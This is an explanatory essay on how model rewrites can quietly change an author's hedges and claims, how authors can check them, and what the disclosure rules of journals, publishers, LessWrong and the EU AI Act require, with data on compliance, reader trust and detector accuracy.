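| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Among passages with a usable verdict in both conditions, rewriting the surrounding text raised the rate of wrong approvals by between 23.3 (GLM) and 60.0 (DeepSeek) percentage points. The checklist then lowered the rate by between 24.0 (GLM) and 76.0 (DeepSeek) points.

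The judges sometimes caught the change. DeepSeek rejected a passage in which "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" had become "We always mistake" it. When the rest of the passage had been rewritten too, DeepSeek approved it, though its response mentioned the "minor 'often' to 'always' shift." With the checklist, it rejected the same text. It had apparently been judging the gist until it was instructed to judge what the text commits its author to. An author who asks "Is this roughly what I meant?" may be applying the same loose standard.

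That last step is a guess, because Kaliutau tested fairly small models and no people. The audit also relied on a single annotator to choose the planted changes and a single model to do all the rewriting. A review of 24 rewritten passages found a possible second change of meaning in 20, so some rejections under the checklist may have been for those changes rather than the planted one. The test included no fully reworded passages that kept every commitment, so it can't show how many good rewrites the checklist would reject. Using the checklist, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages whose only change was an added heading.

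An author who wants a model to check a rewrite will probably get a stricter answer by asking it to compare the certainty, frequency, scope and cause stated in the two versions than by asking it to confirm that the meaning is the same.

### A check on one paragraph

An author can use the same list herself. Suppose Dana has written this paragraph about costs:

> Opening on Sundays would probably cost the town something. The library could shut on Monday mornings instead, when it is often nearly empty. I went in on three Mondays this year and never saw more than six people. Some of my colleagues at the hospital have no other day free.

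Before she opens the chatbot, she lists what the paragraph commits her to, with every "probably", "often" and "some" included. Then she asks for a smoother version and gets this:

> Sunday opening need not cost the town more. The library could close on Monday mornings, when it is nearly empty because most residents are at work. On my visits this year, I never saw more than six people. Hospital staff have no other day free, and families would benefit too.

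It reads well, and on a quick reading it makes the same case. She now goes down her list.

| What the draft commits Dana to | What has become of it | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday opening would probably cost something | It might cost nothing extra | Puts the likely cost back |
| The library could shut on Monday mornings | No change | Leaves it |
| It is often nearly empty then | It is nearly empty then, without exception | Puts "often" back |
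| She saw six people at most, on three Mondays | She saw six at most, on an unknown number of visits | Puts "three Mondays" back |
| Some of her colleagues have no other day free | All hospital staff have no other day free | Puts "some of my colleagues" back |

Four of the five commitments have changed, and none of the changes looks like a mistake in the new paragraph. The missing "three Mondays" is the easiest to overlook because the remaining text is still true, but a reader could now think that she goes every week.

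She also has to check the new paragraph for anything that isn't on the list, because the model may have added it. She finds two additions, and for each she needs a reason to believe it beyond the fact that she agrees with it.

The first claim is that the library is empty on Mondays because most residents are at work. That sounds likely, but she has never looked into it, and for all she knows the regulars stay away because the café is shut. She deletes it. The second claim is that families would benefit. She remembers a colleague saying she would bring her two children on Sundays. That supports only a much narrower claim, so she writes about the colleague instead.

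Dana may also decide that the rewrite is right and her draft was wrong. If closing on Monday mornings saved as many staff hours as Sunday opening used, the change might cost the town nothing. But she would need the hours and the rates of pay before adopting the stronger claim. Reading a confident sentence doesn't give her better grounds for it than she had when she wrote "probably".

The check shows whether the text matches what Dana believed and could support, not whether she was right. Three Mondays would be weak evidence no matter who wrote the text.

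### What each way of working leaves to check

Dana could do this check because she had a draft. An author who starts from a one-line prompt has no list to start from, and the model added every sentence. Before taking responsibility for the text, that author has to find a reason for each claim and look up every fact and source.

Giving the model notes may help less than one would expect. Röttger and colleagues measured how far readers' impressions shifted, averaged over 20 scales that included opinion, clarity and emotion. The average shift was 10.5 points when the model had only a number for how far the writer agreed, and 10.2 when it had the writer's reasons as bullet points. When the model had a full paragraph, the shift was 6.0 points with an instruction to "improve" the paragraph and 4.8 with an instruction to "rewrite" it. These figures measure impressions, and bullet points do give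 an author a list of reasons to check the text against. But bullet points contain few hedges, so the strength of each point depends on the model.

Dictation falls between notes and a draft, depending on how much the author says. If she keeps the raw transcript, it can serve as the record of what she said. She has to compare the clean copy with it, including the connecting words. She also has to check whether she explained the point at all, as the LessWrong commenter discovered.

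An author who uses the model only for criticism has the least wording to check, since none of it comes from the model. Mills rewrote his abstract by hand, then showed it to Claude and got two small objections. He agreed with one and fixed the problem in his own words. A commenter in the LessWrong thread also asks for suggestions and types any changes himself instead of pasting them. A moderator agreed that this avoids the main problem, and thought that people who don't do it for serious writing are arguably making a mistake.

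But a model used as a critic can still supply facts and reasons. If Dana adds a paragraph about pensioners in her own words after the model's objection that she had ignored them, the reason still came from the model. She should ask why she believes it, just as she would with a pasted sentence. Another commenter in the thread cared far more about whether a model had supplied the facts and arguments than about who had chosen the words. Mills advises checking any sources a model finds as one would check the work of an eager intern on the first day, and expecting to discard most of them.

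Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, writes anything on his blog that expresses an opinion or uses "I" himself, and has models proofread it (Willison, 2026). He lets a model update the documentation for his software, but removes remarks such as "This is designed to help make code easier to maintain", because the model made up that rationale. The remark doesn't use "I" and could easily be true, but it gives his reason for doing something, which only he knows.

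This rule is simple to apply, and it spares an author from checking the sentences that are hardest to check. It suits someone who writes quickly and publishes both opinion and manuals. Dana's essay is all opinion, so under this rule Dana would have to write the whole essay.

### How long checking takes

In 2025 LessWrong put a number on the work. Its policy asked authors who used AI for writing assistance to spend at least one minute per 50 words, to vouch for everything in the result, and to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. For a post of 2,000 words, that is

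2,000 / 50 = 40 minutes

The site has since replaced this policy, but the figure is still a useful benchmark. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading the post once takes a little over eight minutes. Forty minutes is enough for nearly five readings, or for one reading and about half an hour of everything else. If the post has 100 sentences, forty minutes works out to 24 seconds per sentence.

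The guideline would give Dana's 50-word paragraph one minute. That is enough time for her to see that an "often" has gone missing, if she has her draft beside her, but not to find out whether library visits really rose in other towns. The check above would take her several minutes. Looking up ten claims at five minutes each would take 50 minutes, before any editing. The policy called its figure a minimum, and that minimum is low for a text full of facts.

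Taking more time doesn't by itself protect an author from the model's influence. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people who finished their posts in under 160 seconds moved furthest in what they wrote towards the side that the model's suggestions supported, by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, but those who took four to six minutes still moved by 0.20. People chose their own pace, so the hurried ones may also have cared less about the subject.

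How thoroughly Dana can check the text in the 40 minutes depends on how much of it the model wrote. If she wrote the 2,000 words herself and the model changed 15 sentences, she has more than two and a half minutes for each change. If the model wrote all 100 sentences from her one-line request, she has 24 seconds per sentence to find her own reason for believing it.

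## What a disclosure of model assistance would have to say

After checking her paragraph on costs, Dana knows which words came from the model, which of its claims she deleted and which one she narrowed. Her readers don't know any of this, but she can tell them some of it in a disclosure, an author's statement of whether and how they used a model.

To judge how far an assisted text reflects its author, a reader needs to know:

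- who formed the claims and decided how strong to make them
- whose reasons the text gives
- who chose the words
- what the author checked, and how

Readers can't reliably infer the answer to one of these questions from the answer to another. Dana could put into her own words an argument that a chatbot gave her, or have a chatbot reword an argument she has been making for years.

### The tool and its purpose

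Authors usually name the tool and the task, as in "I used ChatGPT to improve the language." Some disclosures contain less. MyBibliotheca's *Disclosing AI on ARC and The Commons* (2026) describes a tick box for authors who list their books on its site. Authors who tick it must choose at least one kind of use from a list that includes cover art, writing or story content, editing or proofreading, and brainstorming or outlining. Readers then see an "AI disclosed" badge and the chosen categories, with a note that nobody has independently verified them.

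A disclosure form with a box for "Editing or proofreading" may be enough for someone who only wants to avoid generated novels. But an author who had a model correct her commas and one who had it rework every sentence could both tick that box.

Naming the tool helps a scientist who wants to repeat a study, but readers of an essay can learn little from it. Liao and colleagues found that models edit differently, but few readers know how, and the edits also depend on the request. Readers would probably learn more from knowing that Dana asked for "a more persuasive version" than from knowing which company made her chatbot.

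Penn State University Press' *Artificial Intelligence Use Policy* defines a disclosure as a statement of which tool the author used, what role it had in the work, and what human oversight the author applied to its output. It also requires authors to disclose any "argumentative framing" that a model generated. An author who followed this policy in full would tell readers what part the model had in the wording, how its output was checked, and something about where the reasoning came from.

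### Three disclosures for one essay

Suppose Dana pastes her draft into ChatGPT and asks for a better version. ChatGPT rewords nearly every sentence and adds a paragraph about pupils who need somewhere to revise. She compares the result with her draft, puts her hedges back, and asks a librarian about the pupils. Then she adds a disclosure, which could be as short as this:

> AI was used in writing this essay.

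If an author discloses only that she used a model, readers can't tell how much of the text it wrote. She might have had it correct her apostrophes, or she might have typed a one-line prompt and put her name on the output. A careful reader therefore has to treat every sentence as possibly the model's, including those about the author's own life.

She could be more specific:

> I used ChatGPT to edit this essay.

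A reader told that a model edited the essay may infer that some text existed before the editing, and will probably assume that Dana wrote it and that the reasons are hers. She did write it, but the reasons in the paragraph on pupils aren't hers. If she had asked ChatGPT to review an essay it had written, as some students did, the reasons in the whole essay might not be hers. The statement about editing is true and more detailed than "AI was used", but it could mislead readers more because they are more likely to make assumptions about what it leaves out.

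A disclosure that covers all four points might read:

> I already wanted the library to open on Sundays before I used ChatGPT, because I work Saturdays, and when I have one off the library is full. ChatGPT reworded my whole draft and suggested the point about pupils' exams. A librarian told me pupils do fill the reading room before exams, but I would want Sunday opening even if they didn't. I compared the new version with my draft sentence by sentence. I have not looked into what Sunday staffing would cost.

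A reader can infer from this disclosure that the conclusion and the main reasons are Dana's. Evidence that pupils stay away would weaken the essay without changing her mind, so a councillor who hopes to persuade her should talk about shifts. The phrasing doesn't show how she thinks or talks, but she probably meant any "probably" in the text. If someone challenges the point about pupils, she can name the librarian. Readers should not treat the essay as evidence about the cost of staffing.

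Dana's statement is only 73 words long because she describes the normal case and then lists the exceptions. An author who took most of her claims from a model would need a longer statement, or would have to admit that she can't separate her claims from the model's.

Because a disclosure is itself testimony, readers have to take Dana's word that she compared the sentences, and she may overrate how well she did it. She also has to write the disclosure herself, because if ChatGPT drafted it, the phrase "sentence by sentence" might be there only because disclosures tend to contain such phrases.

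### What rules for authors require

Rules for authors differ in which of these points they cover. LessWrong introduced labelled blocks for model text in March 2026. The *European Journal of International Law* adopted its first policy on generative AI in July. Akira Kato's *Generating the New World* (2026), on the journal's blog, EJIL: Talk!, describes and criticises that policy. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) summarises the guidelines that Oxford University Press issued in September for its books and journals. *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality* (Leung, 2026) explains what JMIR Publications, which publishes research on health and technology, expects of its authors.

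The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, advises book authors in *AI Best Practices for Authors*. The Guild revised this advice in May 2026, but the table follows the earlier wording.

| Rules | What authors must disclose | What they may leave out | Who answers for the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Text that a model wrote or substantially edited, in a block that names the model | Light edits, code, and ideas or facts found with a model but written up by a person | The author, who vouches for everything outside the blocks |
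| EJIL | Use of generative AI, which must also contribute clearly less than the authors do | Probably minimal uses such as language checking, as at other law journals | The named authors, who may face sanctions |
| Oxford University Press | Any significant use of AI tools | Uses that are not significant | The authors, who must review and verify what AI generated |
| JMIR Publications | What the tool did, with the details in the methods section if it was part of the research | Little, since authors in doubt should disclose | The authors, in full |
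| Authors Guild | An appreciable amount of generated text, characters or plot | Brainstorming and copyediting | The author, who usually warrants to the publisher that the work is original |

None of these rules lets an author blame the model for a false claim. The medical publisher JAMA Network, for example, holds authors responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit in its updated guidance, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). The rules disagree about what authors must tell readers or editors.

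LessWrong requires disclosure based on how much text a model changed. Its policy covers text that a model "substantially" edited, and a footnote to that word reads "We'll know it when we see it." A moderator explained in the comments that changes to scattered single sentences count as light editing, but text needs a disclosure block if the model rewrites several sentences in a row or adds a paragraph.

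Authors can apply that line fairly easily, but the amount of changed text is a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. In the essay on self-driving cars, a model reversed a premise within one sentence, and that change would need no label.

A heavily edited post can sometimes go without blocks too, because one moderator offered to review such posts before publication and let authors leave the blocks out if they stood behind the text. This adds an outsider's judgement to the author's own judgement, which the moderators had found unreliable. The review also takes up moderators' time, which may be why the offer is an exception to the rule.

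When Oxford University Press surveyed more than 2,600 researchers worldwide, 74% were unclear about what AI use they should disclose. One of them wrote, "I tend to make sure my AI use is undetectable", and gave that uncertainty as the reason. Clearer guidelines can help, but Heaton reports that only 36% kept a record of how they used AI during their research. Someone who has discussed a paper with a chatbot for weeks without keeping notes may not know which of the paper's arguments were her own.

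In the same survey, 80% said they always cross-check what AI produces. If that is accurate, a disclosure that names only the tool and its purpose leaves out checking that many researchers do, and that would give readers more reason to trust the paper.

EJIL's policy addresses the substance of the help more directly than the others. It requires that the authors' intellectual contribution "clearly outweighs" the model's. An article fails this test if a person who had contributed as much as the model would deserve to be a co-author. In the case of Dana's essay, a friend who suggested one paragraph about exams would be thanked, but a friend who supplied every reason and wrote the text would be a co-author, even if Dana had rewritten each sentence afterwards.

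Kato doubts that anyone can apply this test objectively. Kato argues that legal scholars don't agree on when a research assistant deserves co-authorship, and that even collecting literature requires judging what is relevant. Kato also cites Joseph Weiler's advice to discuss co-authorship with assistants at the start of a project, as a sign that an outsider can't easily settle the matter later. Because sanctions could be severe, an unclear threshold could discourage useful work with models.

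The criticism seems right about the threshold. It is a weaker objection to using the co-author comparison as a guide to disclosure, because an author who knows what the model did can describe it without deciding whether it "outweighs" her own part.

Leung asks for a precise account of what the authors used AI for, where they applied it, and who verified the results. Leung compares this to declaring funding or a conflict of interest, which editors and reviewers also need before they can evaluate a manuscript. Vague disclosures don't save them time. The advice fits research papers well, since readers can trace the conclusions to data and methods. An opinion piece has no methods section, so its author would also need to say where the reasons came from.

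The Authors Guild's rules are stricter about words than about ideas, partly for legal reasons. The Guild says that AI-generated text is not copyrightable, and that an author who knowingly hides it when registering a copyright may be committing fraud. Its model contract requires authors to disclose any AI-generated text to the publisher and to keep it to a minimum. The clause, as quoted by Kill Zone Blog (2026), lets the parties choose between a "de minimis" (negligible) amount and 5%.

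A publisher needs to know how much of a book was generated to register it correctly, but that figure doesn't help much in determining whose argument the book contains. Five per cent of an 80,000-word book is 4,000 words, enough to state its whole thesis. A book with no generated sentences could also rest entirely on an argument that a chatbot suggested.

### The EU rule on published text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required a label on some AI-generated or AI-manipulated text. The rule covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission (2026) interprets both conditions broadly in its guidelines. Communicating opinions counts as informing the public, and matters of public interest include local public services, so an article about library hours would qualify.

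Readers have to be able to notice and understand the EU label when they first see the text. LessWrong's blocks might well fail this requirement. They show the model's name at the top and use a slightly different typeface, but several readers of the announcement didn't notice where the model's text began or ended. A moderator replied that the site wanted curious readers to be able to find out where a passage came from, without constantly reminding everyone. However, the EU label has to disclose only that AI generated or manipulated the text, which is about as informative as "AI was used".

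The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* limits the duty to people and organisations that use AI professionally, so Dana wouldn't have to label her letter even if she lived in the EU and a model had written all of it. A newspaper that generated an article about the library would have to label it. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

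The newspaper can leave out the label if somebody has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or company holds editorial responsibility, which means ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance by people who know the subject, which must at least include checking the facts. A spell-check, a review by another AI system or a quick approval is not enough. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off, the exemption no longer applies.

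The exemption therefore lets informed approval substitute for authorship. Its premise is that readers no longer need to know about the model once a competent person has examined the text and someone is liable for it. This is reasonable for one of the Commission's examples, AI-generated safety warnings that a public official approves. People who read a flood warning want it to be accurate and want someone to be accountable if it isn't, but they don't care what convinced the official.

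Readers of an opinion column do have an interest in whether the columnist thought of the reasons in it. An editor could confirm every fact in a generated column, and the newspaper could accept responsibility for it, even though the columnist thought of none of its reasons. The person who approves the text may not even be the person whose name is on it. So a reader who sees no label can infer at most that somebody wrote the text unaided or that somebody reviewed it properly.

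The rule sets a higher standard of approval than many authors seem to apply. In the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, most writers left the model's paragraph unchanged. Some may have examined it and found it accurate, but accepting it after a glance would not count as review under the guidelines. The condition about later changes is also sensible, because an editor has approved only the version she read.

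LessWrong and the EU can reach opposite results on the same text. If an author has a model rewrite a whole article and then carefully checks every claim, LessWrong still requires a block unless a moderator agrees otherwise. The EU rule lets a professional with relevant knowledge and editorial responsibility publish the same article without a label. LessWrong wants its posts to be the testimony of the people who sign them. The EU exemption seems mainly designed to stop unchecked text from passing as reliable information, so who thought of the sentences matters much less.

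### A model's ideas in the author's words

If Dana takes the point about exams from ChatGPT but writes the paragraph herself, most rules don't require her to disclose it. LessWrong exempts arguments that an author developed with a model's help and wrote up alone. The Authors Guild exempts brainstorming and also allows it in books that carry its "Human Authored" mark, which Publishers Weekly covered in *Authors Guild Rolls Out Human Authored Certification Program* (2025). These exemptions cover much of the help people get from models, since YouGov found that generating ideas was the most common use among people who write with AI.

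The exemptions are reasonable because people pick up ideas from friends, books and radio programmes, and nobody expects them to list every source. One LessWrong user worried that a useful term from a chatbot would count as "borrowed language" and permanently need a label. A moderator answered that the rule covered whole phrases, such as the headings chatbots often write, and encouraged people to talk to models while writing.

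Other rules cover ideas taken from a model. The Authors Guild advises authors to disclose when they follow a model's detailed outline of plot, setting and characters, but it exempts brainstorming. The University of Chicago Press' *AI Guidelines* forbid its book authors to have AI generate arguments, but allow help with online research and surface grammar.

An author making an argument needs to disclose a model's help if readers would otherwise get a false picture of why she holds her conclusion. Dana misleads nobody by leaving out that ChatGPT reminded her to mention parking. But if ChatGPT supplied her main reason, readers will assume that this reason convinced her, and they will be more confident of it because she put it in her own words. One sentence crediting ChatGPT with the reason would correct the mistake.

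### The author's ideas in a model's words

Some rules become much stricter when the author supplies the ideas and the model supplies the words. LessWrong requires a block around any post that a model heavily rewrote, even if the author had long held the views in it. According to the Authors Guild, Amazon requires authors who publish books through its own service to disclose text that a model created, even if they edited it heavily afterwards. They don't have to disclose that a model edited or improved text they created themselves. Amazon didn't show these disclosures to buyers when the Guild wrote its advice.

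Amazon's rule depends on who wrote the first version, which is a reasonable clue to who formed the claims, but a heavy rewrite can still change how strong they are. LessWrong's rule covers such rewrites, but it also gives Dana's own argument the same kind of label as an essay from a one-line prompt, unless she says more. She could add a sentence such as "The argument and examples are mine, ChatGPT chose most of the words, and I checked the result against my draft." If she only skimmed the result, readers can still credit her with the general argument, but they shouldn't rely much on whether the text says "often" or "always".

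### Translation

An author who has a model translate her text made every claim herself, but she may be unable to check the translation. Suppose one of Dana's colleagues writes a letter in Portuguese and a model translates it into English, which he reads poorly. He can explain why he believes everything in his original, but he can't tell whether the English version kept his "provavelmente" ("probably").

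Rules differ on how to classify AI translation. The European Commission lists an AI-supported translation of a human-written article as exempt from the label if people have reviewed it. Amazon counts AI translations as AI-generated content, and MyBibliotheca has a separate category for them. Penn State University Press also requires disclosure when a model translated source materials that the author's argument depends on. This use is easy to forget because the book need not contain any of the model's words. In the Oxford survey, 49% of researchers used machine translation.

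A disclosure for the Portuguese letter should name the original language and say whether someone who reads both languages compared the versions. A link to the original would be better still, because any bilingual reader could then settle a dispute about what the writer meant. If nobody compared the versions, the disclosure should say so, so that a reader who finds an odd or extreme claim can ask about it before blaming the writer.

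### Text mixed sentence by sentence

Labelled blocks work when the model wrote one paragraph and the author wrote the next. But many people go back and forth with the model within each sentence. One LessWrong commenter objected that good writing produced this way rarely separates into human and AI blocks, and a moderator agreed that the site's labelled blocks don't divide such text well. For now, authors can label a mixed section "LLM+Human", and the site is considering ways to show the prompt and how much a person edited the output.

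A finer label, such as the percentage of words the author wrote, wouldn't show which claims came from the model. If Dana wrote "Every table is taken on Saturdays" and the model added "because pupils are revising," the sentence would be 60% hers by word count. That figure wouldn't show that the explanation, the part somebody needs to check, came entirely from the model.

An author of mixed text does better to disclose which claims came from the model than which words did. Dana could write, "ChatGPT and I wrote this together. The explanation for the full tables and the point about pupils came from it, and everything else came from me." To do that, she needs a record of what she believed at the start, such as her first draft or a dated note. She also has to trace each claim to its source, which takes time but may improve the essay. One LessWrong user reported that having to work out how much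 of a sentence was their own and how much was Claude's helped them think clearly.

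## Whether disclosure gives readers what they need

Dana's 73-word disclosure told readers where her reasons came from and what she had checked. A rule that asked every author for such a statement would keep readers informed only under these conditions:

- Authors who used a model say so.
- Their statements are accurate.
- Readers draw the right conclusion, and don't treat a text whose commas a model fixed like one that it wrote.
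- Someone can find out when a statement is false.

### How many authors disclose

Most of the evidence on compliance with disclosure rules comes from science. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had a policy on AI, nearly always one that required disclosure. They then searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 for a statement that AI had helped with the writing. Only 76 papers, about one in a thousand, had one.

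The rate was rising, and reached 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. But He and Bu estimated from the papers' wording that signs of a model were about 40 times as common as disclosures, which puts them in about 17.2% of papers. If every paper with a disclosure had used a model, then among the rest

P(model used | no disclosure) = (17.2 − 0.43) / (100 − 0.43) ≈ 16.8%

A reader who looked for a disclosure and found none had therefore learned almost nothing.

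The true disclosure rate was probably higher, because He and Bu searched the methods and acknowledgments sections, while their survey of policies shows that many journals ask for the statement in a separate section before the references. But the rate would have to be many times higher to close the gap.

Asking authors directly doesn't guarantee an answer either. BMJ Group, a medical publisher, made a question about AI use mandatory in April 2024. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues report in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* that 5.7% of the next 25,114 submissions disclosed any use, while 50% to 76% of researchers say in surveys that they use AI in their work. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because researchers who use AI in their work may not use it for every paper. The American Association for Cancer Research, which requires disclosure, used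 a detector to check the manuscripts themselves. Price (2025) reports in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* that fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their use of AI.

Computer scientists disclose far more often than doctors do. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosures in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference, and in 64% of those submitted to ICLR 2026. For 2027, ICLR made a section on AI use compulsory. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read that section in a random sample of 160 submissions. None said its authors had worked without AI, and 24 described a model doing research work largely on its own. A compulsory section that everyone can read may work better than a question on a submission form,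 but computer scientists may also be less embarrassed than doctors about using models.

Newspapers rarely disclose AI use. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025, and it flagged 9.1% as wholly or partly AI-generated. They read 200 of the flagged articles and found a disclosure in seven. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of news articles. Many of the flagged opinion pieces were by prominent guests. The lack of disclosure matters most in opinion pieces, because their readers need to know whose reasoning they are reading.

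Avi Staiman, who trains researchers to use AI, writes in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026) that authors mainly fear an editor or reviewer will hold their AI use against them. They also, he says, find the rules unclear and the paperwork tedious, and they know that publishers rarely check. Some don't notice that their word processor has a model built in. Staiman's own editing company gets more and more requests to remove traces of AI from texts.

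Writers and readers also disagree about when disclosure is needed. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged invented cases as either readers or writers. Readers thought disclosure was necessary more often than writers did. When a writer had used the model without much deliberate intention, readers saw more need for disclosure and writers saw less.

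### Whether the statements are accurate

Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same disclosure, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. In it, the authors say they used the model only to polish the language and developed every idea themselves. The papers had no authors in common, and Pangram flagged the disclosure itself as AI-generated. It could still be true of all 95 papers, since polishing is the most common use. But it seems to be stock text, and a reader who sees it in one paper will take it for a description of that paper.

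Other disclosures are so vague that they would be true however much the AI did. Leysen and colleagues quote one saying that AI was used to "assist with writing this paper", which could mean correcting the grammar or drafting the whole paper.

The disclosures also tend to cover the uses that readers think least need disclosing. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it is to disclose various uses, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Proposing a new hypothesis scored 3.54, while editing for readability was among the lowest. Yet 96.5% of the ICLR disclosures mention editing, surely in part because more people use models for it. Seventy-one percent of the computer scientists also expected authors to say that they take responsibility for the work, but only 23% of the ICLR disclosures and 2% of the EMNLP disclosures included such a statement.

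### How disclosure changes trust

In 2025 Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann published 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, on how disclosing AI use affects trust. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper on suspicion in book reviews, they found that disclosure lowered trust because people saw the work as less legitimate, and it did so even when people had already suspected AI.

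Schilke and Reimann also found that people lose more trust when somebody else exposes them than when they disclose. That gives an author a reason to be honest only if exposure is likely. Let d be the trust she loses by disclosing, e the trust she loses if she is exposed, and q the chance of exposure. Staying silent costs her less on average whenever

q × e < d

If exposure cost twice as much as disclosure (an invented figure), silence would be the better bet until the chance of exposure reached 50%.

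For *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic (2025) collected 990 evaluations from 261 people, covering six kinds of communication and several levels of AI involvement. Disclosure generally made writers seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable. The drop was largest in social and personal writing, and smaller among people who knew more about AI.

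Some of the drop in trust after disclosure is justified. Someone who learns that a model wrote a letter of condolence learns something about the sender's effort. But it would be a mistake to trust a bus timetable that somebody has checked less because a model wrote it.

Readers seem to take some account of what the model did. Leysen and colleagues cite studies in which readers marked down generated writing more than edited writing, and the label "AI-generated" did harm mainly when people took it to mean that no human was involved. An author who had a model edit her draft is therefore better off saying so than writing "AI was used".

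One experiment found that disclosure helped. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) gave machine-learning experts three versions of a paper's abstract: one written by people, one generated by a model and one edited by a model. According to Leysen and colleagues' summary, experts who knew which was which rated all three higher than experts who had to guess, and most often chose the edited version. Without labels, according to Mohapatra and Pruthi, readers speculated about where the text came from instead of judging its quality. But the experts use models themselves, and when labels were shown, every text had one. An author who discloses using a model when others don't disclose their use is in a worse position, because readers compare her with people who seem to have had no help.

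Labels can also change how closely people check a text. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), an experiment on revising abstracts, participants made substantially fewer edits to human-written abstracts when they knew that a person had written them. If readers respond in the same way, a false "no AI was used" label would mislead them about how the text was written and also lead them to check it less closely.

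Some conferences now use AI in reviewing, so the reader of a disclosure may be a model. Leysen and colleagues took 150 ICLR submissions and changed only the statement on AI use. Six AI reviewers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, then wrote 23,652 reviews. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change any reviewer's ratings compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. All six gave lower ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything. Three did so when it said that AI had planned and run the experiments and drafted the text, with the authors reviewing each step.

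To see whether such penalties matter, the researchers simulated a conference at which one AI reviewer picks the best 27.4% of papers. They added a disclosure of extensive use to one accepted paper at a time, and compared the result with reviewing the same paper again unchanged. Where the penalty was significant, the share of these papers that lost their place was 8 to 18 percentage points higher with the disclosure. The researchers tested only one wording for each level of use, so the reviewers may have reacted partly to the phrasing. Still, authors who made the most use of a model seem to have the strongest reason to understate it. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether a disclosure statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating.

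### What a detector can establish

Detectors are the obvious way to catch a false disclosure. A detector compares a text's wording with patterns learned from human and model writing, and scores how likely it is that a model produced the wording.

Recent tests show that the best detectors seldom flag human writing as AI-generated, though Staiman calls detectors notoriously unreliable. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale tested one for the AACR, which buys such tools but doesn't sell them. They ran it on manuscripts from 2021 to the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT, so practically every flag had to be a mistake. It flagged 0.22% of 18,467 abstracts, 0.07% of the methods sections and 0.03% of the reviewers' comments. The detector was Pangram, according to Price. Russell and colleagues, some of whom work for Pangram's maker,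 cite another outside test that put its false-positive rate at 0.08%. The rate varies with the kind of text, and was about 1% on the older webpages that Bestvater and colleagues checked.

Old manuscripts can't show how often a detector wrongly flags people who write today, some of whom have picked up phrases from chatbots.

They also can't show how much model text a detector misses. Russell and colleagues used a second detector, GPTZero, to check 1,000 of the newspaper articles. GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 98.4% of the articles Pangram had classed as human, but on only 78.4% of those it had classed as generated. When the researchers machine-translated articles into 12 languages, Pangram's scores fell by 13% on average, so a detector can miss model text that has been translated.

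What a flag means also depends on how common assisted texts are. Let s be the share of assisted texts, h the share of them that the detector flags, and f the share of unassisted texts that it flags by mistake. Then

P(assisted | flagged) = h × s / [h × s + f × (1 − s)]

Suppose a detector catches 80% of assisted texts (an invented figure) and wrongly flags 0.22% of the others. The table shows the results when an editor runs it on 10,000 texts.

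| Share of assisted texts | Assisted texts flagged | Unassisted texts flagged | Chance that a flagged text is assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 18 | 98.9% |
| 1% | 80 | 22 | 78.6% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 22 | 26.7% |

The detector is the same in every row and falsely flags about 20 authors each time. If a fifth of authors use a model, an editor can be nearly sure that a flag is correct, but if only one in a thousand does, most of the authors flagged will not have used one. With a false positive rate of 1%, most flags would be wrong even in the middle row.

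The Authors Guild reports in *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026) that publishers have cancelled several books for supposedly containing generated text, and that many authors fear that editors or readers will wrongly accuse them, or that "imperfect AI detectors" will wrongly flag their work. The Guild still asks authors to be open about their use of AI, and warns in *AG Updates AI Best Practices for Writers* that hiding generated text may breach a book contract.

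### What the wording cannot show

Even a perfect detector would show only whether a person or a model chose the words. It would flag Dana's own argument for Sunday opening if a model had reworded it, but would pass a chatbot's argument that her neighbour had put into his own words.

More training data wouldn't let a detector show how a text was written, because its score depends only on the text. Two authors who arrive at the same text get the same score, even if they wrote it differently. Evanko and Di Natale couldn't separate generated text from translated or edited text. Russell and colleagues say the same of articles that Pangram labels "mixed", where only some passages look human, and the label doesn't show what part the model played in writing them.

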